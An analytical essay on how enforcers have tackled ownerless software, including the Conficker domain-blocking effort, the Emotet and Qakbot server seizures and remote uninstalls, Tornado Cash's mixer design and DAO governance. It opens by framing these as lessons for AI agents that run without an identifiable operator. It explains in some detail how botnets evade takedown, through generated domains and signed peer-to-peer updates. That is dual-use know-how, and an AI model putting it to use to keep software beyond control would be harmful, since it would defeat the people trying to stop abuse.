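# What enforcement has worked against botnets, crypto mixers and DAOs, and what it implies for AI agents

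## What "ownerless" means, and what an enforcer can act on

Software is ownerless if it keeps running and either the authorities cannot find its owner or nobody can switch it off. The oldest common form is the botnet, a network of infected computers controlled by someone other than their owners. Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, later made possible programs that nobody can alter after publication, and groups that govern software by vote and whose members may never learn one another's names. Police forces, courts, finance ministries and security companies have tried to stop all these kinds of software, with very uneven results.

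Enforcers' record against botnets, crypto mixers and DAOs is relevant to autonomous AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Such an agent could keep running after its operator has abandoned it, or work for an operator whom nobody can identify. Enforcers have little experience of stopping an agent in either situation, but they have dealt with botnets for more than a decade.

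The word "ownerless" covers three different conditions. The owner may be hidden, so that somebody controls the software but investigators do not know who, or cannot reach them, as with the botnets Conficker and Emotet. Control may be dispersed, so that many people share the power to change the software, as in Ooki DAO, the group behind a cryptocurrency trading protocol. Or nobody may have control, because the developers published code and kept no way to change or stop it, as with the core programs of Tornado Cash, which hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments.

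These conditions call for different responses. A hidden owner can make a mistake and be arrested, but until then can repair the software after every attack. If nobody controls the code, there is no one to arrest for running it and no one who could obey a court order to stop it. There is also no one to patch it, though anybody can publish a modified copy. A single project can combine these conditions, with core programs that nobody can alter, a website that a few named people maintain, and a vote over everything else.

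### How a botnet receives instructions

An attacker builds a botnet by infecting computers with a program that contacts its controller over the internet. Engineers call the channel between them command and control. In the simplest design, every infected machine connects to one central server, usually by looking up a domain name, and collects orders to send spam, flood a website or install another program. *So You Want to Take Over a Botnet* (Dittrich, 2012) describes how early botnets used ordinary chat channels for this. The design is cheap but has an obvious weak point, since anyone who takes over the server or the domain name cuts the operator off from every machine at once.

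A peer-to-peer botnet has no such centre. Each infected machine keeps a list of others and passes instructions along to them. This also makes the network hard to see. Each machine in the Nugache botnet, one of Dittrich's examples, contacted at most about a dozen others a day, and an observer needed a week to find a few hundred machines. Many botnets combine the two designs. Waledac, which sent spam, had central servers at the top, a peer-to-peer layer of relays in the middle and ordinary infected machines at the bottom.

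Defenders respond with a sinkhole, a server they control and to which they redirect infected machines. *Am I Sending Traffic to a "Sinkhole"?* (Ullrich, 2013) describes the usual procedure. After someone discovers the malicious domain, the registrar, the firm that manages the domain's registration, agrees to point it at a name server the defenders chose. The next time an infected machine looks up its controller, it connects to the sinkhole, which logs the connection and sends no commands. A peer-to-peer botnet may have no domain to redirect, so defenders send the machines false entries for their peer lists until they communicate only with the sinkhole.

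The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that collects sinkhole data, passes the logs to network owners and national response teams. A sample entry in Shadowserver's *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports* (2022) records a device in Blantyre, Malawi, infected with the Android malware Hummer at 00:02 on 1 March 2022. A sinkhole doesn't remove the malware, so somebody still has to find the device and clean it. Defenders must also keep the domain registered for as long as infected machines contact it, because the former operator could buy it back if the registration lapsed.

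### Programs on a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, which add entries by a fixed procedure without a central administrator. In practice, nobody can change an entry once it has been added. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs when someone sends it a transaction. All the computers on the network run the same code and record the same result, so shutting one down does not stop the program.

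The Ethereum project's *Introduction to smart contracts* compares a smart contract to a vending machine. Its sample program sells cupcakes for 1 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) each, and only the address that published the program, which the code records as "owner", can restock it. This matters for enforcement because nobody can delete a smart contract by default, but its developers can give themselves powers over it, such as pausing it or sending users to a newer version. A contract is fully immutable, meaning that not even its developers can change or remove it, only if they wrote in no such powers or gave them up permanently.

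Payments on a public blockchain stay visible permanently, as do the sending and receiving addresses. A mixer pools many users' money so that observers cannot easily trace withdrawals to deposits. In a custodial mixer, an operator holds the pool and runs the servers, and users must trust the operator not to keep logs or cooperate with the authorities. Tornado Cash replaced the operator with a smart contract. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) explains how Tornado Cash works.

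Everyone in a given pool deposits the same sum, such as 1 ETH, so that amounts can't be used to match deposits to withdrawals. Before depositing, the user's computer picks two large random numbers, a secret and a "nullifier", and combines them in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. The contract adds the result, called a commitment, to a public list, and the user keeps the two numbers as a private note. To withdraw, the user submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they know the numbers behind one commitment on the list without revealing which one. The user also reveals the nullifier, and the contract pays only if that number hasn't been used before. *zkMixer* (2025) explains that without this check, one deposit would fund any number of withdrawals.

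The money should go to a fresh address, but a fresh address has no ETH to pay the network's transaction fee, and topping it up from an old address would restore the link that the user wants to break. The user can instead go through a relayer, a paid third party that submits the withdrawal and covers the fee. On a withdrawal of 1 ETH, the relayer might keep 0.02 ETH and leave 0.98 for the user.

*Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) gives the example of a mixer into which 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ETH. Any withdrawal could belong to any of them, so an observer who guesses has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. In general the chance is 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of deposits still in question, and *Tutela* (2022) shows how *n* shrinks when users are careless. If 900 of the 1,000 give themselves away, for example by reusing an address, a guess about any of the other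 100 has a one in 100 chance of being right, however careful those users were. The survey *SoK* (2025) concludes that user behaviour and relayer patterns can make *n* far smaller than advertised. Anyone who frightens some users away from a mixer therefore weakens the protection of the rest, which is not true of most software.

### How a DAO decides

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that governs software or funds by votes of token holders. The tokens are tradable, and more tokens generally mean more votes. The Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, describes the process in *Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs)* (2024). A holder makes a proposal, generally to change the smart contract code, and the others vote. In some DAOs the contract then carries out the result automatically. In others, holders vote on a message board or in a chat group,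 and one or more developers must update the code by hand. Moving the common funds often requires several signatures, such as four out of seven.

Where developers or signatories have to act, an enforcer has specific people to look for. Even fully automatic voting may leave control fairly concentrated. The original developers often keep a large share of the tokens, and the Law Commission reports low turnout and some evidence of highly concentrated holdings. If a founder holds 400 of 1,000 tokens and only 500 are voted, including all of the founder's, the founder casts four fifths of the votes.

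### Five levers

A lever here means something an enforcer can act on. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) lists infiltration, action by internet providers, sinkholes, and arrest and seizure as ways to take down a botnet. The list must be broader to include software that has willing users and no servers of its own. Five levers cover both botnets and such software: infrastructure, the software's own protocol, intermediaries, the people who build or run the software, and its users.

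Several of the plainest examples come from booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, in which a flood of traffic knocks a target offline. In December 2022 the FBI acted on infrastructure by seizing 49 domain names belonging to the largest booters, so visitors landed on a police notice instead. Intermediaries can also act. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that PayPal closed accounts linked to booters in 2017, and that the booters' revenue dropped until they switched to cryptocurrency.

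An enforcer acts on the protocol by using the software's own rules against it. Microsoft's 2010 operation against the Waledac botnet included planting false entries in the relay layer's peer lists, which the infected machines accepted as real. An enforcer acts on builders and operators through arrests, prosecutions and lawsuits. One leader of the group behind the Mariposa botnet once connected without his usual anonymizing service, exposing an address that led Spanish police to him.

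Enforcers can also act on users, who are the easiest target to overlook. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks elsewhere continued to rise, but the apparent effect vanished shortly after the adverts ended.

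These levers overlap, and not all of them are available in every case. The FBI's seizures went through companies such as Cloudflare and Namecheap, so an enforcer who wants to seize infrastructure often has to go through an intermediary. The owners of a botnet's infected machines are its victims, and the users whom a warning might deter are the criminals who rent it. An immutable contract runs on a worldwide network that also carries everyone else's transactions, and the protocol has no settings left to change. Unless the code has a flaw, an enforcer can act only on the relayers, exchanges and websites around the contract, the people who built it, and those who use it.

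### How to judge a result

How much an intervention achieved depends on whether the activity stopped, how soon it returned, whether anyone removed the software or only cut it off, and who bore the burden.

An activity can resume soon after it is disrupted. In January 2009, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked out which unregistered domains the Torpig botnet would contact next and registered them first. They controlled the botnet for about ten days, until its operators noticed, updated the malware and took it back. An activity may also resume under a new name, and a count of activity under the old name would miss it.

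The third question is whether an action disrupts software, by cutting it off from its operator or users, or eradicates it, by removing it from the machines it runs on. Authorities disrupted Avalanche, a criminal hosting network for some twenty strains of malware, in 2016, but machines infected through it were still connecting to Shadowserver's sinkholes in 2022. Eradication is sometimes technically possible. In 2008, researchers at the University of Bonn found bugs in the Storm botnet's software that let them enter an infected computer and kill the malicious process. But eradication means running code on strangers' machines without their consent, which Dittrich considers the most aggressive response available and the hardest to justify legally and ethically.

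Enforcement can harm uninvolved people. When a working group pursued the operators of the Mariposa botnet, the operators retaliated with a flood of traffic at 900 megabits per second, which disrupted service for hours for bystanders on the same networks. Action against a mixer can also deprive lawful users of privacy.

Official announcements answer few of these questions. INTERPOL's *Spotlight Cybercrime Impact* credits one operation of August 2025 with over 1,200 arrests and more than 11,000 "malicious infrastructures disrupted". Those figures measure police work and don't show whether crime fell. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* called an operation successful the day after it took place, gave no number of infected machines, and mentioned that partners were still identifying infections. These claims may all be true, but the agency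 that ran each operation chose the figures and published before the disrupted networks had time to recover.

Sinkhole counts are better because they continue after a takedown is announced, but they count internet addresses, not machines. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) explains that this can undercount, because an office full of computers can share one address, or overcount, because a provider can reassign one computer to many addresses. This overcounting grows the longer the count runs. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) tracked the Hajime botnet with crawlers, programs that query a peer-to-peer network for its members, and logged 881,616 addresses over eight months but an average of about 14,300 bots a day. Either number could appear in an announcement. Daily counts made by the same method and compared over months are more reliable.

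Blockchain records are even more complete, since every deposit and withdrawal is public. But they show addresses rather than people, and one person can hold hundreds of addresses. Use can also be measured in several ways. *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, by the blockchain data company Bitquery, distinguishes the number of deposits, the value passing through the mixer, the number of depositors, the money held in it and its share of Ethereum's traffic. In August 2026, some of these measures indicated that use had recovered and others did not.

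The strongest evidence comes from studies that measure the harmful activity itself, using several independent sources, and compare it with what would have happened without enforcement. Vu and colleagues did this for the booter seizures of December 2022, combining four sets of attack records with web traffic and forum posts. Over half of the seized sites returned, within a median of one day, but their new domains drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits, so by that measure the operation worked. Attack volumes also fell, in one dataset from about 45,000 a week to 25,000, but recovered within about six weeks. Even the temporary fall may have been partly seasonal, because two of the four datasets also show a significant drop the previous Christmas, when no sites were seized.

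Action against ransomware gangs may work better than practitioners expect. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues followed 17 extortion gangs that had active "leak pages", where gangs publish data stolen from victims who refuse to pay, when the authorities intervened. Seven gangs stopped, eight carried on and two took new names. Nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security specialists they interviewed had expected seizing a leak page to be mainly symbolic, yet it was the measure most often associated with a gang closing down. Seventeen gangs are too few for a statistical test, and leak pages don't list victims who pay promptly.

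## Conficker: blocking the domains a worm would call

Conficker is a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. It began infecting Windows machines on 21 November 2008 and soon joined millions of them into a botnet. Its owner was hidden, and it had no fixed central server for the police to seize. The people who fought it relied mainly on domain registries, the intermediaries that keep the master lists of domain names under endings such as .com, .org or .cn.

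Conficker exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks before the worm appeared, but many people hadn't installed the patch. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, cites an estimate that 30 per cent of Windows computers were still unpatched in January 2009.

### How the worm found its operator

Earlier botnets usually connected to a few dozen fixed domains, which defenders had become good at blocking. Conficker's author instead used a domain generation algorithm, a procedure that computes a fresh list of domain names from the date. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, worked out how the algorithm operated by reverse-engineering the worm's first two variants, A and B.

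An infected machine first fetched the date from a popular website such as Google or Baidu. It used the date as the starting value for a random number generator, a formula whose results look random but are always the same for the same starting value. The results determined a name of five to eleven letters and one of five endings: .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz. The machine repeated this until it had 250 names. Microsoft's *conficker domain information* (2009) lists puxqy.net, elvyodjjtao.net and arpsyp.com among those for 12 February 2009. The machine then tried to connect to the names on its list. If it found a server at one of them, it requested a file, checked it and ran it. Variant A repeated the whole routine every three hours.

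All machines infected with the same variant computed the same 250 domain names on a given day. The operator could compute them too, register one in advance and wait for the machines to connect.

Defenders could do the same calculation. *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* (Krebs, 2009) describes how researchers at SRI International, a non-profit institute, infected test machines, set the machines' clocks forward and read off the names for future days. By registering a name, defenders could count the machines that connected to it. They couldn't give those machines orders, because Conficker ran only files that carried the operator's digital signature. This restriction also ruled out uninstalling the worm remotely, which police later did with Emotet.

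Variant B followed on 29 December. It also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, and each day it computed a different list of 250 domain names under eight endings. Microsoft's *The story of Conficker* (2009) puts the total for both variants at 500 names a day. If defenders blocked 499 of them, the operator could still register the last one and reach every online machine infected with the variant that generated it.

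The security company FireEye had just failed at a much easier case of domain blocking. In November 2008 internet providers shut down the servers behind Srizbi, a botnet that sent billions of spam emails a day. Srizbi's machines had a fallback algorithm that produced only four domain names every 72 hours. FireEye registered those names for a few weeks, but stopped as the costs mounted. A day later, on 25 November, unknown people registered the next names and Srizbi began sending spam again. FireEye understood the algorithm, but it was paying alone, with no end in sight, for something that benefited everyone who used email.

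### Blocking without a court order

By January 2009 another firm, Support Intelligence of San Francisco, was registering 500 Conficker names a day at its own expense. On 28 January it asked for help from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), ICANN's chronology, records that several companies contributed to the fees. Neustar, the registry for .biz, took the matter to ICANN's security advisers because the arrangement was "fundamentally unsustainable".

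The solution was to have registries block the names instead of buying them. A registry controls the list of names under its ending, so it can reserve a name or point it at a sinkhole without selling it. The registries for .com, .net and .org had contracts with ICANN that forbade them to reserve names on their own initiative, but ICANN agreed to waive that rule and its fees. On 3 February, ICANN, the FBI, security researchers and three registry companies met in Atlanta. The three companies, VeriSign, Afilias and Neustar, ran all five endings that variant A used, so the people at the meeting could agree to block its entire list.

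This was the start of the Conficker Working Group, a voluntary coalition with no formal authority. Its researchers computed the daily lists and sent them to the registries, which blocked the names or directed them to the group's sinkholes. China's registry joined quickly. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every name for the next ten days. The same day, Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the conviction of the worm's author.

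Some of the computed names already had owners. The working group investigated each one, and if it couldn't confirm that a site was legitimate, the registry or registrar took the site down. One name on the list for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected machines might have overwhelmed the company's website if the company hadn't redirected the name to a sinkhole. The working group closed a few legitimate sites by mistake and restored them when the owners complained. The Rendon Group calls the error rate surprisingly low, but concedes that some might question the right of volunteers and registries to close sites without regulatory oversight.

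With the fees gone, blocking the domains mostly took labour. Many members worked nights and weekends, and the registries paid their own expenses. In the InternetNews.com article *Conficker*, Afilias said it had blocked more than 300,000 domain names and expected to pass a million within the year.

### Fifty thousand names a day

The worm's author was evidently following all this. On 16 February, four days after the group's announcement, researchers identified a version that could receive updates without contacting a generated domain. Variant C, which Microsoft calls D, came soon afterwards. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) reports that it was designed to generate 50,000 new names a day under 110 top-level domains, starting on 1 April 2009. Most of the added top-level domains were national ones, run by organisations over which ICANN had little power.

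Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) reports that a machine with variant C picked 500 of the 50,000 names at random and tried them once a day. Each name had a 1 per cent chance of being among a given machine's 500, so an operator with one unblocked name would reach about 1 per cent of the machines that day. With *k* such names the share is roughly 1 − 0.99^*k*. Ten names would reach about 9.6 per cent, slightly less than 10 because some machines would try more than one of them.

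The worm's author could no longer reach every machine with a single name. Symantec suggests the author gave this up because few servers could cope with three million machines connecting at once. But the defenders' task was still close to impossible. If they blocked 99 per cent of the list, 500 names remained, and an operator who registered all of those would reach more than 99 per cent of the machines in a day. An operator willing to wait could use far fewer. Symantec estimated that one new name each day would reach a third of the botnet within a month. The formula above gives a lower figure, 26 per cent after 30 days, because it allows for machines reached more than once.

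The group had less than three weeks to enlist more than 100 national registries. ICANN had never tried to contact them all in an emergency, and some of its contact details were out of date. It sent each registry an explanation of the threat and a list of names to block. Some registries refused to act without a court order, but the list changed every day, so even a one-day delay could defeat the purpose. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. A few replied that blocking names this way would break their national rules, but the great majority cooperated.

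Nothing happened on 1 April, despite weeks of alarming press coverage. The Rendon Group states that the working group blocked all of that day's domains. This is hard to reconcile with the Rendon Group's own account of registries that couldn't take part, and with Piscitello's statement that nobody expected complete participation. The working group certainly blocked most of the list, but the arithmetic shows that this would not have stopped a determined operator.

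### What got through

The blocking had already failed in a small way. Some machines upgraded to variant C on 5 March. Then, on 10 and 17 March, the group overlooked two domains through human error, and more machines with variant B upgraded. (Elsewhere in its history, the Rendon Group gives the number of domains as three.) In all, nearly a million computers received variant C.

Those computers could now receive files without using domain names. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) describes a peer-to-peer channel in which infected machines found one another by scanning the internet. When two machines connected, they compared the version numbers of the latest file each held. The machine with the newer file sent it, and the other checked the signature before accepting it. A machine that had a file to share stopped computing domain names. An operator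 could therefore place one signed file on a few machines, and the network would distribute it. In September 2009, Porras and colleagues wrote that defenders had no way to obstruct this channel comparable to blocking domains.

About a week after 1 April passed uneventfully, the operator used the peer-to-peer network to send a new variant, E, to machines that already had C. E installed the Waledac spam program and a fake antivirus product that cost victims $50 to $100. The variant deleted itself on 3 May.

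So the registries kept the operator from reaching most of the botnet, but not the computers infected with variant C, which had a second channel. A year after the worm's release, between five and thirteen million computers carried variant A or B, while the number of addresses showing variant C had fallen from over a million in April to between 300,000 and 400,000.

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Conficker Working Group, and all but one called the effort a success or a qualified success at slowing the worm and keeping its author from launching a major attack. Those who had also hoped to clean the infected machines described that part of the work with phrases such as "absolute failure" and "barely even touched".

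The interviewees were judging their own work, and their favourable conclusions are harder to confirm than their unfavourable ones. Nobody detected the worm's author using the botnet after variant E, even though the author could still reach some machines through the peer-to-peer network. Blocking domains can't explain why those machines apparently went unused. The Rendon Group suggests that the publicity may have scared the author off, and several interviewees believed that a truly determined author would have found a gap in the blocking. The blocking clearly made the botnet harder to use, but how much harm it prevented depends on what the author wanted to do, which nobody has established.

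### Six years of clean-up

The failure to clean the infected machines is much better documented, because the sinkholes kept recording them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 for 62 countries to find out how fast infections disappeared and whether national clean-up programmes made a difference. Countries including Germany, Japan and Australia had set up such programmes, in which internet providers typically told customers that their computers were infected and directed them to help with removing the malware.

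Conficker suited the question well because its operator had abandoned it, so a fall in the count reflected clean-up rather than a new move by the attacker. The main difficulty was that an infected machine could be counted more than once if its IP address changed. Counting addresses over a week would have made Germany, where they typically change every 24 hours, look far worse than the Netherlands, where a subscriber can keep one for months. Asghari and colleagues therefore used the average number of addresses per hour, divided by the number of broadband subscribers. They also discarded readings distorted by sinkhole breakdowns.

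They then fitted each country's figures with a curve that rises in an S-shape to a peak and then falls by a constant percentage each week. After the peak, the number of infected machines is *H* × e^(−γ*t*), where *H* is the number at the peak, *t* is the number of weeks since then and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, which means that infections fell by 37 per cent a year. At that rate, infections take about a year and a half to halve and nearly five years to fall by nine tenths. The decline was 23 per cent a year in the slowest countries and more than 50 per cent in the fastest.

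In most countries, infections peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the registries began blocking domain names. Blocking cut infected machines off from the operator's instructions, but Conficker could copy itself without them and kept spreading until it ran short of vulnerable computers.

The national programmes had no visible effect on the growth, the peak or the decline. The difference in rates of decline between countries with and without a programme could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.54). Only a handful of countries had programmes, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. The result doesn't support the successes that the German centre reported on the basis of website visits and completed clean-ups, but it doesn't show that organised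 clean-up is useless either.

Asghari and colleagues found that most infected machines were on the networks of consumer internet providers, so the programmes had been targeting the right networks. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data to providers. The providers may have decided that a botnet without an operator wasn't worth the expense of cleaning up. If so, the success of the blocking weakened their incentive to act. That would have been a mistake, because a machine open to Conficker is open to other malware. Over six weeks in late 2014, 15 per cent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's logs. A stricter day-by-day comparison gave 6 per cent.

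Two North American providers told the researchers that they had warned customers about Conficker. Some customers ignored repeated warnings, and others were soon infected again. In many countries the botnet shrank more slowly than the market share of Windows XP and Vista, so the owners of infected machines were slower than average to replace them.

Differences between countries had more to do with software piracy and technological development, which together accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in peak infections, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. At the same level of development, countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times those of countries with low piracy. This is a correlation, but piracy could plausibly raise infections because people with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable their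 software.

Arrests had little to do with the decline in Conficker infections, which began before them. In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people connected with a $72 million fake antivirus business that had used Conficker. The arrests concerned that business rather than the writing of the worm. Wikipedia's article *Conficker worm* reports four arrests, with one man pleading guilty and receiving a four-year sentence.

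Nearly a million machines were still infected when Asghari and colleagues published their study. Twelve years after the worm's release, the security company Bitdefender was still detecting it up to 150,000 times a month, according to *After 12 Years, Malware's puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die*.

Most registries stopped helping before the worm died out. Nearly all the national registries had agreed to continue until the end of 2009, but some soon announced that they would stop, citing the cost and doubts about their legal position. Ziegast (2021), who helped to run the sinkhole, told a conference of domain name engineers in *Does the DGA work?* that by February 2021 only two of the 110 registries were still helping with variant C. Ziegast had received domain lists only up to 2020, because nobody had expected to need them for longer. Machines with variants A and B were still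 connecting about 500 times a second, though many of those connections could come from the same machine, since one computer with variant A can make up to 2,000 attempts a day. One organisation answered "Sadly, yes" when Ziegast asked the people who used the data whether another year of registrations was worthwhile.

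## Emotet and Operation Endgame: seizing servers and removing malware

The coalition against Conficker cut infected computers off from the worm's operator but left the computers' owners to remove the worm, and many did nothing. In 2021 police went further against Emotet, a botnet that also had a hidden owner but relied on central servers. Police took over those servers and used them to uninstall the malware worldwide.

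Emotet appeared in 2014 as a banking trojan, a program that steals online banking logins. According to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021), its operators later sent huge waves of spam to infect computers, then charged other criminals to install their own programs on them. The customers included ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. In *Operation Reacharound*, Paganini (2021) lists TrickBot among the programs that Emotet delivered. TrickBot was itself a botnet, and its operators also worked with ransomware gangs, so one click on an email could expose a company to three criminal groups in turn.

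### Taking over the servers

Emotet's operators hid their main servers behind other machines. Each infected computer carried a list of addresses for a first tier of servers, many of them ordinary web servers that the operators had hacked. The first tier only forwarded messages to a second tier, which passed them to the machines the operators used to run the botnet. Anyone who examined an infected computer could find the first tier, but blocking one of those servers did little because the computer tried the next address. Police had to trace the connections back through the tiers and seize the important servers at the same time, before the operators could move. This was possible only because Emotet had central servers, which some botnets don't have.

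The authorities announced the takeover, which police called Operation Ladybird, on 27 January 2021. Authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took part, and Paganini reports that they gained control of at least 700 servers. Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated the work with Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors from different countries work together. In Ukraine, police arrested two people suspected of keeping the servers running.

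Infected computers regularly fetched updates from Emotet's servers. The police replaced the update with their own file, which the computers downloaded as usual. The file changed the addresses where the computers looked for instructions, so they contacted a police server instead of the operators' servers. This method could not be used against Conficker because it checked the signatures of its updates.

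SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that by mid-April 2021, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, had redirected more than 50,000 infected systems to its servers. The police file, EmotetLoader.dll, also contained an uninstaller set to run at 1 p.m. on 25 April by each computer's own clock. It deleted the Windows service and the registry entry that started Emotet whenever the computer was switched on. It then tried and failed to move the malware's file to a temporary folder, and closed the program. The file could therefore stay on the disk, but nothing would start it again.

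The BKA wanted the three-month delay so that it could keep collecting evidence from the infected systems and identify them, allowing their owners to clean them thoroughly. Thorough cleaning mattered because the uninstaller removed only Emotet, not any TrickBot or ransomware that Emotet's customers had already installed.

### The return through TrickBot

Emotet was gone for almost ten months. On 14 November 2021, researchers at the German security company G DATA saw machines infected with TrickBot try to download Emotet.

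Cryptolaemus, a research group that had helped the police map Emotet before the takedown, told The Record that the gang had used TrickBot this way before and that the researchers had known it might do so again. The gang had also set up new command servers but wasn't yet sending spam, and Cryptolaemus thought the new botnet was still small.

The uninstaller apparently worked, because the Emotet gang had to rebuild using machines already infected with TrickBot, a partner's botnet that the January operation had not touched. The gang also still had its program and skills, and the two arrests in Ukraine evidently removed no one it needed. Microsoft had gone to court to shut down TrickBot's servers in October 2020, but TrickBot's operators, most of whom were still free, replaced them. Some of the machines used to bring Emotet back may originally have caught TrickBot from Emotet, though nobody seems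 to have checked.

The second Emotet grew but was short-lived. By March 2022 the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries. The spam stopped in July 2022, resumed for a few weeks in November, and returned in March 2023. Emotet became inactive that spring.

It is hard to credit the police with this ending. During 2022 Microsoft began to block macros, small programs inside Office documents, in files that came from the internet. Emotet had mostly spread through such macros, and its operators tried several other kinds of attachment without regaining their old reach. The TrickBot gang also broke up in 2022. In 2024 police were still asking the public for information about the man they believed to be behind Emotet, whom they knew only as "Odd". The takedown gave Emotet's potential victims ten months of relief and took away the gang's existing network. That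 is a good result for one operation, but it didn't stop the gang permanently.

### Changing files on strangers' computers

Police need legal authority over a criminal's server to seize it. Removing malware also changes computers that belong to victims, most of whom have never heard of the operation or agreed to it.

In the United States, the authority comes from Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Until December 2016, a judge could generally approve a search only within the judge's own district, though a botnet's victims may live in all 94 districts. An amendment now lets a single judge approve remote searches of computers anywhere if a suspect has used technical means to conceal the computers' location, or if a hacking investigation involves damaged computers in five or more districts. Officers must make reasonable efforts to notify the people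 whose computers they search.

The rule allows officers to search computers and to seize or copy information, but doesn't mention repairs. US authorities have treated deleting malware as a kind of seizure. In April 2021, the month of the Emotet uninstall, the FBI used a warrant under the rule to delete hundreds of web shells from Microsoft Exchange email servers. A web shell is a small program that lets an intruder control a server remotely. The FBI didn't ask the servers' owners first, and it didn't fix the flaw the hackers had used to get in or look for other malware.

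US officials were more cautious about Emotet. The FBI stressed in its affidavit that foreign officers, not its own agents, had replaced the malware on a server outside the United States, according to an analysis by the security company Malwarebytes quoted in SearchSecurity. Malwarebytes called sending code through a botnet "a thorny topic" even when the intentions are good.

The BKA presented its part as a measure under the law of criminal procedure. It said officers quarantined the malware and redirected the computers to identify them and seize evidence. That reasonably describes the redirection but fits the uninstallation less well, because deleting a program gathers no evidence. The BKA's other stated aims, helping owners to clean their systems and preventing further offences, have more to do with protecting the public than with investigating a crime. The uninstaller also ran on infected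 computers in other countries, and it is not obvious how German law could authorise changes to them.

The practical objection is that police can't test their code on every machine it will reach. An infected computer might control a hospital device or a production line. Its owner never had the chance to refuse, and might have wanted to preserve the malware as evidence. A state that gets used to altering private computers for their owners' benefit may later do so for less popular reasons.

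Supporters can reply that the owner had already lost control of the computer, and that the alternative is to leave a criminal in control of it. Infected computers also harm other people, by sending them spam or attacking their networks, so the decision isn't entirely the owner's. Conficker is the best evidence for this side, because leaving the clean-up to owners and their internet providers mostly failed.

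That record strongly supports removing malware remotely when the police code is small and does one thing. Police should still tell the owner, because someone who never learns of an infection has no reason to change stolen passwords or look for whatever else the intruders installed.

### Qakbot: a second test

The FBI tried the same approach again in August 2023 with Qakbot, also called QBot, another botnet that had started in bank theft and moved on to supplying ransomware gangs. Agents gained access to its servers and identified more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. With a court's approval, they redirected the computers to FBI servers, which sent each one a file that shut down Qakbot and disconnected the computer from the botnet. The authorities also seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency but made no arrests.

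In October 2023, researchers at the network company Cisco reported that people linked to Qakbot had been emailing ransomware since early August and had continued after the FBI's operation. The operation had captured the servers that controlled infected computers, but apparently not the equipment that sent the spam. In December, Microsoft found a new version of Qakbot in a small campaign against hotels and similar businesses.

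In May 2025 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian living in Moscow, whom they accuse of leading the group. They allege that after losing the botnet, Gallyamov and his partners switched to getting into companies by flooding an employee's inbox with unwanted subscription emails, then posing as the IT department and offering to help. According to the indictment, they were still doing this in January 2025. The prosecutors also moved to confiscate more than $24 million in cryptocurrency from Gallyamov, who remained out of their reach.

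The operation lastingly reduced the number of computers running Qakbot, since the new version never came close to the old botnet's size. But it did not protect the companies that received the fake calls from IT. The Emotet and Qakbot cases suggest that an uninstall lasts on the machines it reaches, but that operators who stay free will find new machines or a new method, as Qakbot's operators did within a few months.

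### Repeating the strike

European and North American police have since moved from single large takedowns to a continuing campaign called Operation Endgame. Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024) presents the campaign's first round, in May 2024, as a follow-up to the Emotet takedown.

Each round hits several malware families in the same week. The main targets have been droppers, which get onto a computer to install other malware, and infostealers, which collect passwords. Emotet's return shows why police might prefer to hit several families at once. If they had disabled TrickBot in the same week as Emotet, the Emotet gang would have had to look for help elsewhere. The May 2024 round targeted TrickBot, along with IcedID, Pikabot, Smokeloader and Bumblebee.

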